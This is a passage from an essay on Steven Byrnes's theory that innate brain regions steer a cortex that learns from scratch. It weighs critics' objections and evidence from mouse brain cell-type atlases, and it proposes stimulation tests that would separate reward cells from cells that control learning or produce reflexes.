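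Byrnes also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise aggression, and others that organise parenting and sociability. An Asterisk essay that supports the theory describes a hypothalamic circuit that makes isolation unpleasant for mice and leads them to seek company. This is the kind of evidence a reward account needs, because it connects a motive to a state the animal acts to change. The same essay says the details of the theory are far from validated.

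Byrnes accepts that some innate features of the brain are not rewards. The learning subsystem has an innate architecture, learning rules and settings such as learning rates. The steering subsystem can also act directly, as when an expanding dark shape overhead makes a mouse run, and can force attention onto faces. Byrnes's claim is therefore compatible with every non-reward channel, and the disagreement is about how much each channel contributes to what an animal comes to want.

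Some critics think Byrnes underestimates architecture and learning rates. They note that areas of the cortex differ visibly in structure, which might reflect different innate settings. Brain regions also mature at different times, with sensory and motor areas ahead of the prefrontal cortex, so evolution could shape what people learn by changing the schedule. One critic speculates that strong curiosity combined with late puberty might explain much of the variation in people's aptitude for science. This combines a reward with a timing change, and the critic offers no test to separate them. Byrnes replies that hardly anyone believes the cortex is completely uniform, and that the reward function and the learning algorithm both shape adult behaviour.

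Other opponents reject learning from scratch. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that the cortex contains innate modules for particular problems. Another group compares evolution to pretraining an artificial network, and thinks that a newborn's cortex already has useful weights. Byrnes also notes that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly takes the opposite view, citing Morton and Johnson's work on newborns as evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. But even if the cortex starts with no knowledge of faces, Morton and Johnson's theory holds that an orienting bias guides its learning, and that bias need not be a reward.

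### What the count of cell types shows

Supporters of the two-system view also cite the distribution of cell types in the brain. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei across the mouse brain and sorted them into 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neuronal. They found the greatest diversity of cell types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla.

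Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this pattern with Byrnes's division, and thank Byrnes for the idea. A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, so the cortex has many neurons but relatively few types. Each drive or reflex solves a different problem and needs its own cells. Chen and Macosko therefore describe the steering subsystem as a reward function with many dimensions. They cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or an experience like social isolation.

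*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), another atlas of the mouse brain, shows that the many cell clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are more alike than those elsewhere. It also shows that single areas of the cortex contain more clusters than many of the small deep nuclei. How much more diverse the deep areas look therefore depends on how different two cells must be to count as separate types, and on whether we compare whole regions or their parts.

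Even a large difference in diversity wouldn't show that the extra cell types serve rewards. Chen and Macosko explain why deep areas need special circuits with the example of swallowing, an innate policy that requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal holds its breath. The periaqueductal gray is one of the most diverse structures in Langlieb and colleagues' atlas. In finches, dopamine neurons in this area help a young bird store its tutor's song, so at least some cells there control when learning happens.

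A small number of cell types also does not show that evolution has left the learner unchanged. Chen and Macosko accept that the genome specifies the learning subsystem's algorithms and settings, and they interpret modest differences between cortical areas as adjustments to them. They also note that the cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in about 6 million years, mainly by making more copies of existing circuits. This changed the learner greatly but needed few new instructions. Counting cell types gives some idea of how much the genome specifies in each area, but changing a single setting, such as a learning rate, can alter behaviour throughout life without adding a cell type.

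The fruit fly shows that the disagreement can depend on how reward is defined. According to the Asterisk essay, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the *mushroom body*, a centre for learning. The essay treats these as many separate training signals from a steering system. But if a reward is a single number for the whole learner, the system is mostly architecture, because the wiring determines which signal trains which compartment. Such wiring could give two pathways different errors, which no single reward could do if the pathways started out equal.

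Experiments like those on the striatal tail could sort the steering subsystem's cells by function. If an animal works to start or stop activity in a group of cells, that activity acts as a reward or punishment. If stimulating the cells changes what the animal learns, but the animal neither seeks nor avoids the stimulation, the cells are more likely to control the learner. Stimulation that directly produces a movement, without any learning, would suggest a reflex. A group of cells might do more than one of these things, so all three tests would have to be run on the same cells.
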